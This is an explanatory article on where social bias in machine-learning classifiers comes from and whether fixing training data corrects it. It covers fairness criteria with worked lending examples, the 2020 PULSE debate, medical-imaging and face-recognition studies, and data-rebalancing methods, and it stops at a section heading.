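# Training and test data as the place to correct social bias in machine-learning classifiers

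## What does it mean to say that a classifier is socially biased?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a set of categories. Lenders use classifiers to decide on credit, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to flag illness, and courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most classifiers are built with machine learning. Developers give a program examples labeled with the right answers, rather than writing the rules by hand, and the program finds patterns that connect the examples to the answers.

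People call a classifier socially biased when it treats some social groups worse than others in a way they consider unfair. A group here means people who share a socially important attribute such as sex, race or age, as recorded or perceived in the data, though people dispute where one group ends and another begins. Often the unfairness is in the classifier's mistakes. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two well-known cases from the 2010s: facial-analysis programs that performed much worse on dark-skinned women, and a risk-assessment program for American courts that wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Data are only one of the things that shape a classifier, and there are several ways to measure a gap between groups, but people often blame the data for such gaps and try to fix them by rebalancing the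 data.

### How a classifier learns

Suppose a lender wants to automate its loan approvals, an example that Suresh and Guttag follow from start to finish. The developers gather the records of 1,000 people. Each record has features (income, occupation, existing debts) and a label, which is what the model should learn to predict. Here, the label is whether the person paid back an earlier loan. The developers use 600 records as training data and 100 to compare versions of the model. They set aside the remaining 300 as test data until the model is finished.

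The model itself is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It turns an applicant's features into a score between 0 and 1. A loss function then measures how far the score lies from the label, and the training program alters the adjustable numbers, a little at a time, to make the average loss smaller:

average loss = [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

Here x is a person's features, y the label, f the model, ℓ the loss function and n the number of training examples. Every example has the same weight in this average, so a large group has more weight than a small one. If 400 training records belong to group A and 200 to group B, a change that cuts A's error rate by one percentage point and raises B's by one and a half still improves the average.

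To turn scores into decisions, the developers must also pick a threshold above which the lender approves a loan. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show in their textbook chapter *Classification* that a threshold of one half gives the fewest errors when the score is the true probability of repayment. If a bad loan costs the lender more than a missed good one, the threshold should be higher. Finally, the developers run the model on the 300 test records and count its errors. That count reliably predicts future performance only if future applicants resemble the people in the test data.

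People make choices at every stage of building a classifier. For a lending classifier, they choose the task, such as predicting repayment rather than the size of loan a person could manage. They choose a label, such as a repayment record, to stand in for creditworthiness, which nobody can observe directly. They choose whether to collect examples from past applicants, credit card holders, or all residents of a state. They also choose the loss function, the threshold, and the architecture, which is the structure of the model that stays fixed during learning, such as the type and arrangement of a neural network's layers. A developer who "fixes the data" changes the labels or the examples but leaves the task, architecture, loss function, and threshold unchanged.

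### Statistical, inductive and social bias

Some of the confusion about biased classifiers comes from the word itself, which had technical meanings long before anyone accused a model of sexism.

In statistics, bias is systematic error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with random error, which may distort any one result but balances out on average. A kitchen scale that always shows 50 grams too much is biased in this sense, and weighing the flour ten times does not correct the error. According to Hoiem's university lecture *Data Bias and Fair ML*, a biased estimate does not converge to the true value even with infinitely many samples.

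Inductive bias is a model's built-in tendency to learn some patterns rather than others. No program can generalize from examples without it. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, illustrate it with a model that can draw only straight lines. The model needs just two points to find a relationship that is truly linear, but it will be wrong about a curve such as y = x² however much data it gets. (For points on that curve spread evenly between x = −1 and x = 1, the best straight line is y = 1/3.) Architecture and loss function are both sources of inductive bias, and developers often introduce it deliberately.

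In public debate, "bias" means social bias, which *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, usually in a way considered unfair. Social bias overlaps with statistical bias but is not the same. For example, a model that overestimates everyone's income by the same amount is statistically biased but may not wrong any particular group.

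Researchers disagree about whether a social bias can exist without any error. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, use "bias" only for systematic error. On their definition, a real and properly measured difference between populations is not a bias, however unfair it may be. Suresh and Guttag, by contrast, use "historical bias" for cases where the data are perfectly measured and sampled but the world they describe still leads the model to harmful results. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also affects when to stop correcting a dataset. Anyone who accepts the narrow definition can stop once the dataset matches the world, even though it may still need changing on the wider definition.

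### Systemic bias

The wide definition relies on the idea of systemic bias, which is disadvantage that institutions produce through their ordinary operation. Schwartz and colleagues, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), make it one of their three categories of bias in AI, alongside statistical and human bias. They say it comes from procedures and practices that favour some social groups and disadvantage others. It need not be intentional and can result from "the majority following existing rules or norms". Their main examples are institutional racism and sexism, and they also include buildings and services designed without disabled people in mind.

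In the same scheme, statistical bias covers errors that arise when a sample does not represent the population, or when a model is too simple or poorly fitted to its data. Human bias covers systematic errors in individual and group thinking, most of them unconscious. In its news release on the publication, NIST gave the example of a person's neighbourhood influencing how likely the authorities are to consider them a suspect.

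*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points to the gap between men's and women's average incomes, which it attributes to long-lasting social barriers. A lender who records income with perfect accuracy brings that gap into the training data. A classifier trained on that data may then approve fewer women, even if the sample is sound and the lender's staff are free of prejudice.

### Measuring a gap between two groups

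Suppose the lender's 300 test records include 200 people from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 120 people repaid, so the base rate (the share of a group that truly belongs to the category the model is predicting) is 60%. In group B, 36 people repaid, a base rate of 36%. These invented figures show what the finished model would have decided about each person.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
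| Repaid, model approves (true positives) | 108 | 27 |
| Repaid, model refuses (false negatives) | 12 | 9 |
| Did not repay, model approves (false positives) | 12 | 3 |
| Did not repay, model refuses (true negatives) | 68 | 61 |
| Accuracy: correct decisions out of all decisions | 176/200 = 88% | 88/100 = 88% |
| False positive rate: approvals among those who did not repay | 12/80 = 15% | 3/64 = 4.7% |
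| False negative rate: refusals among those who repaid | 12/120 = 10% | 9/36 = 25% |
| Precision: repayers among those the model approves | 108/120 = 90% | 27/30 = 90% |

The lender's model is equally accurate for both groups, but reliable borrowers in group B are two and a half times as likely to be wrongly refused as those in the other group. Researchers have turned the intuitions behind such comparisons into formal criteria. In the notation used here, Ŷ = 1 means the model approves the applicant, Y = 1 means the person repaid, and G is the person's group.

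Demographic parity holds when the approval rate is the same in every group: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). The model approves 120 of 200 people in group A (60%) and 30 of 100 in group B (30%), so it fails this criterion. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to the criterion on two grounds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, at matching approval rates. Second, even a perfect model fails the criterion whenever base rates differ. Here, a perfect model would approve 60% of A and 36% of B.

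Hardt and colleagues instead proposed equalized odds, which requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. That is, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) must equal P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for y = 0 and for y = 1. A perfect model always meets this criterion. The lender's model fails both parts, because its false negative rates are 10% in group A and 25% in group B, and its false positive rates are 15% and 4.7%. A looser version, equal opportunity, considers only people who should be approved. The model fails this too, since it approves 90% of them in group A and 75% in group B.

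Predictive parity holds when a positive answer is equally likely to be correct in every group: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B). The model meets this definition exactly, with a precision of 90% in each group. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Representation Bias in Data* that some definitions also cover negative answers. The model narrowly fails this stricter test, because 15% of the people it refuses in group A had repaid, compared with about 13% in group B.

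Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, so it depends on how finely one divides people. Dividing them only into A and B gives a worst-group accuracy of 88%. Dividing them by label as well gives accuracies of 90% for repayers and 85% for non-repayers in A, and 75% for repayers and 95% for non-repayers in B. The worst-group accuracy is then 75%, which shows the harm to B's reliable borrowers.

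On the same table, the classifier therefore meets one criterion, narrowly misses another and fails several. When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot in general satisfy all the criteria at once. Which errors do the harm depends on what "positive" means. In this example a positive is the result the applicant wants, so false negatives do the harm, whereas in a model that predicts crime or default a positive counts against the person, so false positives do.

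### Ways in which data can be defective

Gaps like these can start in the data in several ways.

- A dataset may contain too few examples of a group. Suresh and Guttag cite ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, about 45% of them from the United States and only 1% from China. Perfect sampling is no cure if a group is rare to begin with: pregnant people might make up 5% of the adults in a medical study, and the model would have less to learn from in their case.
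- Group and label may be tied together. If nearly all the nurses in a set of photographs are women, a model can do well by detecting women. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, built a harmless version with handwritten digits and a coloured strip that usually matched the right answer. Their model reached 94% accuracy on data of that kind, but only 38% on the worst combination of colour and answer once they broke the tie.
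- The labels may be wrong, and more often wrong for one group. This is label bias. If doctors miss a painful condition more often in women, "diagnosed with the condition" will understate how many women have it.
- Measurement may be poorer for one group, or simply different. If managers watch one factory more closely than another, its workers will have more recorded mistakes even when they work equally well.
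- A feature may act as a proxy, carrying information about group membership without naming it. Deleting the column marked "sex" therefore achieves little. As *Classification* explains, many weak clues, such as the websites a person visits, can together reveal it with high accuracy. (Suresh and Guttag use "proxy" more broadly, for any measurement that stands in for something unobservable.)

Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) conclude in *Bias in Machine Learning* that bias in the process of building a model may or may not affect the model's bias, and that the effect is sometimes good. For instance, a developer might deliberately over-sample a rare group.

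The 2021 version of Suresh and Guttag's framework lists seven sources of harm, not all of them in the data. Historical, representation and measurement bias arise as people generate the data, and most of the defects above are of these kinds. Aggregation bias arises when developers fit one model to groups for whom the same features mean different things, as when a general language tool misses the local meaning of an emoji among young people in Chicago. Learning bias arises when modelling choices widen a gap in performance, as when shrinking a network to save memory makes it less accurate on rare cases. Evaluation bias arises when the benchmark, the shared test set on which developers compare models, does not represent the people the model will serve. Deployment bias arises when people use a model for a purpose its makers did not intend, as when a judge uses a score meant to predict future crime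 to help decide the length of a sentence.

Classifiers can show similar bias for different reasons. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that it had too few examples to learn from, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. A colleague has a model that learns to rate job candidates from résumés and human-assigned scores, and it rarely recommends women. He collects many more women's résumés, but the model does not improve. His labels were people's judgements of quality, and the new résumés were labelled in the same way, so adding them did not correct any bias in those judgements.

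## Why do many researchers trace a classifier's bias to its data?

Much of the case for putting data first is that a larger group counts for more in the average loss. When two groups need different rules but the classifier can use only one, training produces a rule that suits the larger group, even if nobody involved prefers that group and the program doesn't refer to it.

### How a majority sets the rule

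Suppose a lender scores every applicant, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both group A and group B. Group A has 900 people, and everyone in it who scores at least 50 repays, while group B has 100 people, and everyone in it who scores at least 40 repays. The model can learn only one cutoff, c, and it approves everyone at or above it.

A cutoff between 40 and 50 produces errors in both groups. The model wrongly approves the people in A who score between c and 50, or (50 − c)% of that group. It wrongly refuses the people in B who score between 40 and c, or (c − 40)% of that group. The total number of errors is therefore:

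9 × (50 − c) + 1 × (c − 40) = 410 − 8c

Raising the cutoff by one point removes nine errors in A and adds one in B, so the total falls until the cutoff reaches 50. Above 50, errors rise in both groups. The best single cutoff is therefore 50, which misclassifies 10 of the 1,000 people, or 1%. All 10 misclassified people are reliable borrowers in B, so the error rate is 0% in A and 10% in B.

With 500 people in each group, the total becomes 5 × (50 − c) + 5 × (c − 40), which is 50 errors whatever the cutoff.

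| Cutoff | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Overall, 900 in A and 100 in B | Overall, 500 in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 0% | 9% | 5% |
| 45 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 0% | 10% | 1% | 5% |

Balancing the groups thus makes the even-handed cutoff of 45 as good as any other, but no better. It would be the best cutoff under a slightly different loss function, which penalises an error more the further a person's score lies from their own group's true cutoff. The best single cutoff is then the average of 50 and 40, weighted by group size, which is 49 for the original population and 45 for the balanced one.

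A model that can tell the groups apart can use a cutoff of 50 for A and 40 for B and make no errors on either, even with 900 people in one group and 100 in the other, provided it has enough examples from B to locate the second cutoff. The mix of groups would also make no difference if both had a true cutoff of 50. It matters here because a score of 45 is below the cutoff for A but above the cutoff for B, and a model that can't tell the groups apart has to treat that score the same way in both.

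A second reason researchers trace bias to data is that models can learn misleading patterns from it. Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, told Communications of the ACM that researchers put their effort into models and forget that "in some ways models are just a mirror of the data". In one of his examples, a large photo collection often shows crabs on dinner plates rather than in their natural habitat. In a more serious example, images of tuberculosis often come from poorer countries with older scanners, so a model can learn to recognize the scanner instead of the disease. According to the article, any good learning system will find this pattern, so redesigning the model may not help. A developer can remove the pattern by adding images of healthy patients taken on the older scanners.

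### The PULSE exchange

The best-known public argument about this view took place on Twitter in June 2020. It was about PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a small, blocky picture of a face into a sharp one. PULSE is an image upsampler, not a classifier. As *Image Resolution in Black and White* explains, it uses StyleGAN, a neural network that generates realistic faces, and adjusts a generated face until its shrunken version matches the blocky input. Many different faces shrink to the same blocks, so the missing detail has to come from the kinds of face that StyleGAN tends to generate.

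On June 20 a user posted an image of a white man that PULSE had generated from a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama. VentureBeat reported that other outputs showed Muhammad Ali as white and gave Asian women white features. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *New AI is amazing at depixelating images*, PULSE's creators wrote that the bias was "likely inherited from the dataset" but that there could be other factors.

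Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of neural networks, was more definite: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He wrote that the system made everyone look white because its developers had pretrained the network on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), which contains mainly pictures of white people. Exactly the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal, he wrote, would make everyone look African.

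LeCun gave a fuller argument in the posts that followed, which Andrey Kurenkov collected in an article for The Gradient. Seven years earlier, LeCun wrote, most machine-learning systems relied on features that people designed by hand, and those features were a primary cause of bias. A designer might, for example, choose facial measurements that distinguish some people better than others. By 2020 developers were feeding raw inputs such as pixels into generic neural networks, which learn their own features, and that left data as the primary source of bias. He added that choosing one type of network over another would not in itself bias a system towards certain types of people. He thought the most efficient remedy was to equalize how often each category appears during training, which would force the network to use the features that matter for every category.

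Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team and co-wrote Gender Shades, a study of bias in commercial facial analysis, replied that he could not "just reduce harms to dataset bias". She referred him to a tutorial in which she had argued that fairness also depends on society. LeCun answered that he had never said systems were biased *only* when data were. He then listed five causes of social bias:

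1. the data, including how people collect and format them
2. the features and their design
3. the architecture
4. the objective function (the loss function, in the terms used here)
5. the way people deploy the system

He also accepted that anyone who builds on another team's pretrained model inherits its biases, but he still held that PULSE's bias clearly came from the data.

Most of the technical objections were to the general claim. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, pointed out that learning algorithms have inductive biases of their own. LeCun replied that he meant everyday social bias, which is a fair distinction. Isbell also argued that if networks learn all their own features, designers can supply their knowledge of the world only by finding perfect data, which may be a poor way to design a system. Yoav Goldberg wrote that some systems are biased whatever their data, that a completely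 unbiased dataset is practically impossible, and that models often amplify a small bias. Maxim Raginsky considered LeCun's view a bold assertion that needed proof. He observed that researchers usually explain what a network learns by the interaction of architecture, data, training algorithm and loss function, and that they cannot drop that explanation when the subject is bias. Dirk Hovy had just published a study that identified data as only one of the common sources of bias in language systems.

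El Mahdi El Mhamdi gave the example of a system trained on the whole American population. With a loss whose best answer is the average, he wrote, almost everyone will look white, while with a loss whose best answer is the median, more people might look Black. He may have had the direction wrong. If 70 faces out of 100 have a skin tone of 0 and 30 have a skin tone of 1, the average is 0.3 and the median is 0, so the median does not reflect the minority at all. His main point still holds, because the two losses give different faces from the same data.

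Another reply, from Alex Rubinsteyn, was that equalizing the categories is itself an algorithmic choice. The lending example lends this some support. Duplicating the records from group B so that each appears nine times looks like a change to the data, and multiplying the loss on each of those records by nine looks like a change to the algorithm, but the total to be minimized is the same.

Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, ran an experiment close to the one LeCun had imagined. Online workers first judged the race of people in 1,000 FFHQ images, labelling 69% of the faces white, 4% Black and 27% neither. The researchers then trained a later version of StyleGAN on three sets of 12,000 faces, which were 80%, 50% and 20% Black and otherwise white. As LeCun had predicted, the racial mix of the generated faces matched that of each training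 set, within the margin of error.

They also tested truncation, a common setting that makes generated images look better by keeping them closer to the average face. A moderately strong setting cut the share of Black faces from the generator trained on FFHQ from 4% to zero. When most of the training faces were Black, truncation increased the share of Black faces instead. So the data determined which group was in the majority, and how far that majority grew depended on the truncation setting the developers chose after training.

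### Changing the mix in medical images

A classifier that makes too many mistakes about Black people has a different problem from a generator that draws too few Black faces. The most direct evidence that a classifier's bias comes from its data is from training the same model repeatedly while changing only the mix of groups in that data.

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models on sets of chest X-rays in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images showed women. The X-rays came from a public collection of 112,120 images, labelled for 14 conditions such as pneumonia and hernia. Every split had 48,568 images, with the same number of images of each disease for men and women. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and tested each model on men and women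 separately. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Models trained only on men did consistently worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. Even when a sex made up a quarter of the training images, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Balanced models did not differ significantly from single-sex models on the sex those models were trained on. Replacing half the images in an all-male training set with images of women therefore caused no detectable drop in performance on men.

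Neither the total amount of data nor a difference in base rates can account for the result, because the training sets were the same size and had the same rate of disease. The researchers found the same pattern with three architectures and in a second X-ray collection, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one network or one hospital. All three architectures, however, belonged to one family, convolutional networks. Because the total number of images stayed fixed, a set with a smaller share of women also had fewer women, so the experiment cannot show whether a model needs a larger share of women or simply more of them.

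Later work suggests that the effect occurs only in some cases. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, again with the total fixed. They used chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured handwritten digits, and grouped the examples by attributes such as age, sex and source. For some attributes the mix had no effect. A chest X-ray model, for example, did equally well on older patients whether or not this round of training included any. For other attributes the mix mattered a good deal. A skin-image model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had trained on no images from that source.

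The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit. Patients with support devices had made up less than 20% of the data in an earlier round of training, yet adding more of them brought no improvement. Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on the model's internal representation, the set of numbers into which it converts each image before deciding. If images with the same label have similar representations in both groups, examples from one group are about as useful as examples from the other. If the groups' representations are far apart, the model needs examples from both. The researchers proved a version of this for models in which only the last layer is retrained, and in their experiments the distance between groups correlated with the effect of changing the mix of groups in the training data.

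Alloula and colleagues' set-up may also explain part of the contrast with Larrazabal and colleagues. They started from a model already trained on a random sample of the same dataset, so even their "0%" models had some earlier training on the missing group. The model in the 2020 study had trained only on everyday photographs before it trained on X-rays.

Anatomy may also explain why more images of women do not always help. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray* (2023) looked at breast tissue, which can leave the lungs underexposed in an X-ray and is known to complicate radiologists' work. Alloula and colleagues list that paper among those in which performance on women's images stayed level, or sometimes fell, as the share of women rose. Including equal numbers of images from each group is of limited use if one group's images contain less of the information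 needed to classify them.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested a model on the three public collections that record age and sex, and the model still did better on men in all three. It also did worse on younger and older patients, who were under-represented in training. The age result fits the data explanation but does not confirm it without retraining, since a disease may be harder to see in young or old patients.

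### Face recognition in East and West

Outsiders rarely get to choose a commercial system's training data, so they have to look for indirect signs of its effects. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011) found one such sign in the developers' location. Psychologists had long known that people recognize faces of their own race more accurately than other faces, largely because of the faces they see from infancy onwards. The researchers tested whether the same was true of algorithms, using entries from an international competition that NIST ran in 2006. They averaged the scores of five algorithms from China, Japan and Korea to create an "East Asian" algorithm, and the scores of eight from France, Germany and the United States to create a "Western" one. Each combined algorithm judged whether two photographs showed the same person.

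The first test covered about 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces and 3.4 million pairs of Caucasian faces. At the strict settings that security systems use, where the algorithm must almost never match two different people, the East Asian algorithm was more accurate on East Asian faces and the Western algorithm was more accurate on Caucasian faces. A second test used only 80 pairs, chosen so that the East Asian and Caucasian faces were similar in age and sex, and measured accuracy across all settings. Both algorithms were more accurate on Caucasian faces, but the difference was far larger for the Western algorithm.

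Differences in training data would explain the crossover in the first test. If one group's faces were simply harder to recognize, both algorithms should have struggled with that group. But Phillips and colleagues had no access to the training sets or source code, and they called their hypotheses tentative. They did know that all the teams had taken part in an earlier competition whose dataset was 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian. Every algorithm had probably trained on many Caucasian faces, and the East Asian developers had probably added more faces from their own region. That would also explain the lopsided second result.

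NIST saw a similar pattern in December 2019, when it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs. When the algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false positives (matches between different people) were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for Caucasian ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such dramatic difference between Asian and Caucasian faces, and a number of algorithms from China reversed the usual pattern. Patrick Grother, the report's lead author, called the results "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data may produce fairer outcomes, but stressed that NIST had not examined the causes.

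NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with results from 2025, distinguishes false positives from false negatives. Gaps in false positives appear even with good photographs and can come from under-representation in the training data. False negatives, where the algorithm fails to match two pictures of one person, depend heavily on image quality. Poor lighting of dark skin can cause them, or a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people. More varied training data might help a model cope with such pictures, but a better camera would address the problem directly.

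### Counting people in web data

Nobody outside the companies could count the faces used to train those algorithms. LAION-400M, by contrast, is a public collection of about 400 million images and captions from the web, and developers have used it to train widely known models. It had no labels describing the people in its images until Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues published them in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* in October 2025.

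They had recovered about 376 million of the image–caption pairs, and used a detection program to draw a box around every person. After they discarded boxes too small to judge, 199.9 million remained, in 107.5 million images. To label perceived gender, they ran three vision-language models on a sample of three million boxes and selected 100,000 on which all three, or in some cases only two, agreed. They used these to train a classifier, which labelled the rest. It was 97.2% accurate on held-out boxes of the same kind, and 95% and 90% accurate on two outside datasets. They labelled perceived race or ethnicity in a similar way, with 87.4% accuracy. Two people also checked a sample of 648 images. Their agreement with the classifier about race or ethnicity was moderate to high, and almost as close as their agreement with each other (0.64 against 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement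 and 1 is perfect agreement).

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women; the rest were mixed or unclear. White people made up about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. Race was unclear in more than half the boxes. Among images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, the share of men was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole. The share of people perceived as Black was 51% higher, and the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about triple.

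The researchers then asked how well such counts predict the behaviour of models. They took more than 2,000 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions that contained it and kept the images that showed only men or only women. They measured bias in the data as the share of these images that showed women.

They compared it with two kinds of model. CLIP scores how well a piece of text fits an image, and people can use it as a classifier by offering it several captions and taking the best match. Its bias for a word c was

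d(c) = (average similarity of c to images of women − average similarity of c to images of men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

Stable Diffusion creates images from text. For each word, the researchers used it to generate up to 100 usable pictures and calculated the share that showed a woman.

A straight line through the points for all the words predicted model bias from data bias rather well. For the main CLIP model, R², the fraction of the variation between words that the line accounts for, was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which set of test images the researchers used. Results for 11 other CLIP models were similar. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 and 0.63. Girrbach and colleagues summarize these results as showing that the co-occurrence of gender and concept predicts 60–70% of gender bias in the models.

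R² measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever its slope, so that summary doesn't mean that data cause 60–70% of the bias and the models cause the rest. If a model exactly doubled every skew in its data, R² would be 1, although half the resulting bias would be amplification. Some of the unexplained 30–40% may also come from data, through indirect links. For example, a word might rarely appear beside men but often appear beside other words that do. Girrbach and colleagues mention this possibility and leave it to future work.

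The evidence is also correlational, because the researchers did not retrain any model on altered data. They note that measuring how much optimizers and sampling strategies change the inheritance of bias would require training CLIP from scratch. Stable Diffusion had been trained on parts of a larger dataset related to LAION-400M, which they only expected to have a similar mix of concepts. Shared labelling errors could also strengthen the correlation. Their classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden, and one of the three models that helped to train it also labelled Stable Diffusion's pictures. If such models tend to label any half-hidden person in a sailor's uniform as a man, the error affects both sides of the comparison. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with images of people who were not white.

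### Retraining on altered data

An earlier experiment had supplied some of the missing causal evidence for CLIP, though with a different dataset. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models on a billion image–caption pairs each. They trained some models on the original data, some on a version in which they had balanced men and women and removed the correlation between gender and occupation, and some on one version followed by the other.

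Balancing the data reduced two kinds of bias. The first was a tendency to favour "man" over "woman" for images that gave no clue to either. It depended mostly on the data the model had seen last, even if these made up only 10% of training. The second was the association between gender and occupation, which rose or fell gradually with the time a model spent training on each version of the data. Because the researchers controlled the data and the bias changed with it, this is much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation across words. Using more of the original data did not reduce the first kind of bias, and training on it for longer made the second worse. But Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concluded that balancing was not enough to make such models behave fairly in the tasks people later use them for.

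*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compares chest X-ray classifiers trained on synthetic images from CompDiff with classifiers trained on images from an older generator, RoentGen-v2. Across 48 training configurations, the median AUC gain from CompDiff's images was positive in all ten sex, race and age groups, including those for which the classifiers had performed worst with RoentGen-v2's images. Better training images can therefore improve a classifier's performance for a badly served group without reducing it for others.

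*BiasEdit* (2026) had a more mixed result with web photographs of doctors and nurses. The method detects that doctors in the training images tend to be men and nurses women, then edits images to weaken that connection. Developers then train a classifier on the edited data. Accuracy on people who did not fit the stereotype, such as female doctors, rose from 44.0% to 53.1%, while accuracy on those who did fit it fell from 92.4% to 88.3%. The gap shrank from 48 percentage points to 35, but nearly a third of that reduction came from the lower accuracy on people who fit the stereotype.

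## How is training data rebalanced, and how much does it help?

Rebalancing changes how much each kind of example counts in training. Developers usually work with cells, which are combinations of group and label. A lender with two groups of borrowers has four cells: the people in group A who repaid, the people in group A who did not, and the same two for group B.

- They can drop examples from large cells. The developer picks a target size, usually that of the smallest cell, keeps that many randomly chosen records from every cell, and discards the rest before training starts.
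- They can repeat examples from small cells. The developer keeps every record but draws from the small cells more often, so that each batch of training examples contains about as many from one cell as from another.
- They can reweight the loss, multiplying the loss on each example by a number that is larger for small cells. On paper this is the same as repeating examples.
- They can collect more examples of the people who are missing.
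- They can generate synthetic examples. SMOTE, a method from 2002, takes a record from a small cell, finds a similar record in the same cell, and invents a new one that lies between them. Newer methods train a generative model on the cell.
- They can remove the particular examples that do harm. The developer estimates how each training example affects the worst-served group and deletes those that make its results worse.

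Repeating or reweighting examples adds no new information about group B, because both methods reuse the same people's records. Collecting more data does add information, but it may not produce the balance the developer wants. If only 20% of group B repays, 600 more ordinary applicants from B will include about 120 repayers and 480 non-repayers, so the group's base rate will stay at about 20%.

### One dataset, three kinds of balance

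Suppose a lender has 1,000 records. Group A has 400 people who repaid and 400 who did not, and group B has 40 who repaid and 160 who did not. The base rates of repayment are therefore 50% for group A and 20% for group B.

Group balance gives both groups the same total weight, 500, so each record in A has a weight of 500/800 = 0.625 and each record in B has a weight of 500/200 = 2.5. The base rates stay at 50% and 20% because repayers and non-repayers in the same group have the same weight.

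Joint balance makes group and label independent, so that a person's group carries no information about whether they repaid. The usual weights come from a method called reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012:

w(y, g) = P(Y = y) × P(G = g) / P(Y = y, G = g)

The numerator is the share of records a cell would have if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. Here, 44% of people repaid, 20% belong to group B, and 4% are repayers in B, so each repayer in B gets a weight of 0.44 × 0.2 / 0.04 = 2.2. The weight is 0.7 for non-repayers in B, 0.88 for repayers in A, and 1.12 for non-repayers in A. With these weights, the repayment rate is 44% in both groups, while A still counts as 800 people and B as 200.

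Weighting the four cells equally gives each a total weight of 250. This again makes group and label independent, but it also changes the group sizes and the overall base rate.

| | A, repaid | A, did not | B, repaid | B, did not | Base rate in A | Base rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 400 | 400 | 40 | 160 | 50% | 20% |
| Group balance | 250 | 250 | 100 | 400 | 50% | 20% |
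| Joint balance | 352 | 448 | 88 | 112 | 44% | 44% |
| Equal cells | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 50% |

A model learns different things from these three datasets. If it is given each applicant's group and is flexible enough to learn the true probabilities in its training data, changing a group's base rate multiplies the predicted odds of repayment by the same factor for everyone in the group. Making the cells equal moves the odds in B from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four, so an applicant in B whose real chance of repaying is 30% (odds of 3:7) gets a score of 63% (odds of 12:7). The same applicant would score 57% after joint balance and 30% after group balance.

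If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 50%, joint balance therefore has the same effect as training on the original data and using a threshold of 56% for group A and 24% for group B. Group balance would not change this model's decisions. It matters when a model has to compromise between the groups, as in the earlier example where both groups shared one cutoff.

If the lender balances by dropping records, the choice also determines how many remain. Equal cells leave only 160 of the 1,000, since the smallest cell has 40 people. Group balance leaves 400 and joint balance about 455.

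In *FairBalance*, Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) concluded that the weights that bring a model closest to equalized odds must make the base rate the same in every group, which joint balance does and group balance does not. They showed that if the classes are also weighted 1:1 in each group, a smoothed version of the "average odds difference" is zero on the training data. That measure averages the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, so it can be zero when the two gaps cancel out, for example when one group's true positive rate is ten points higher than another's and its false positive rate is ten points lower. Yu and colleagues assume that every label is correct. On eight real datasets, their method improved equalized odds with little or no loss of predictive performance.

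### Simple balancing against complex methods

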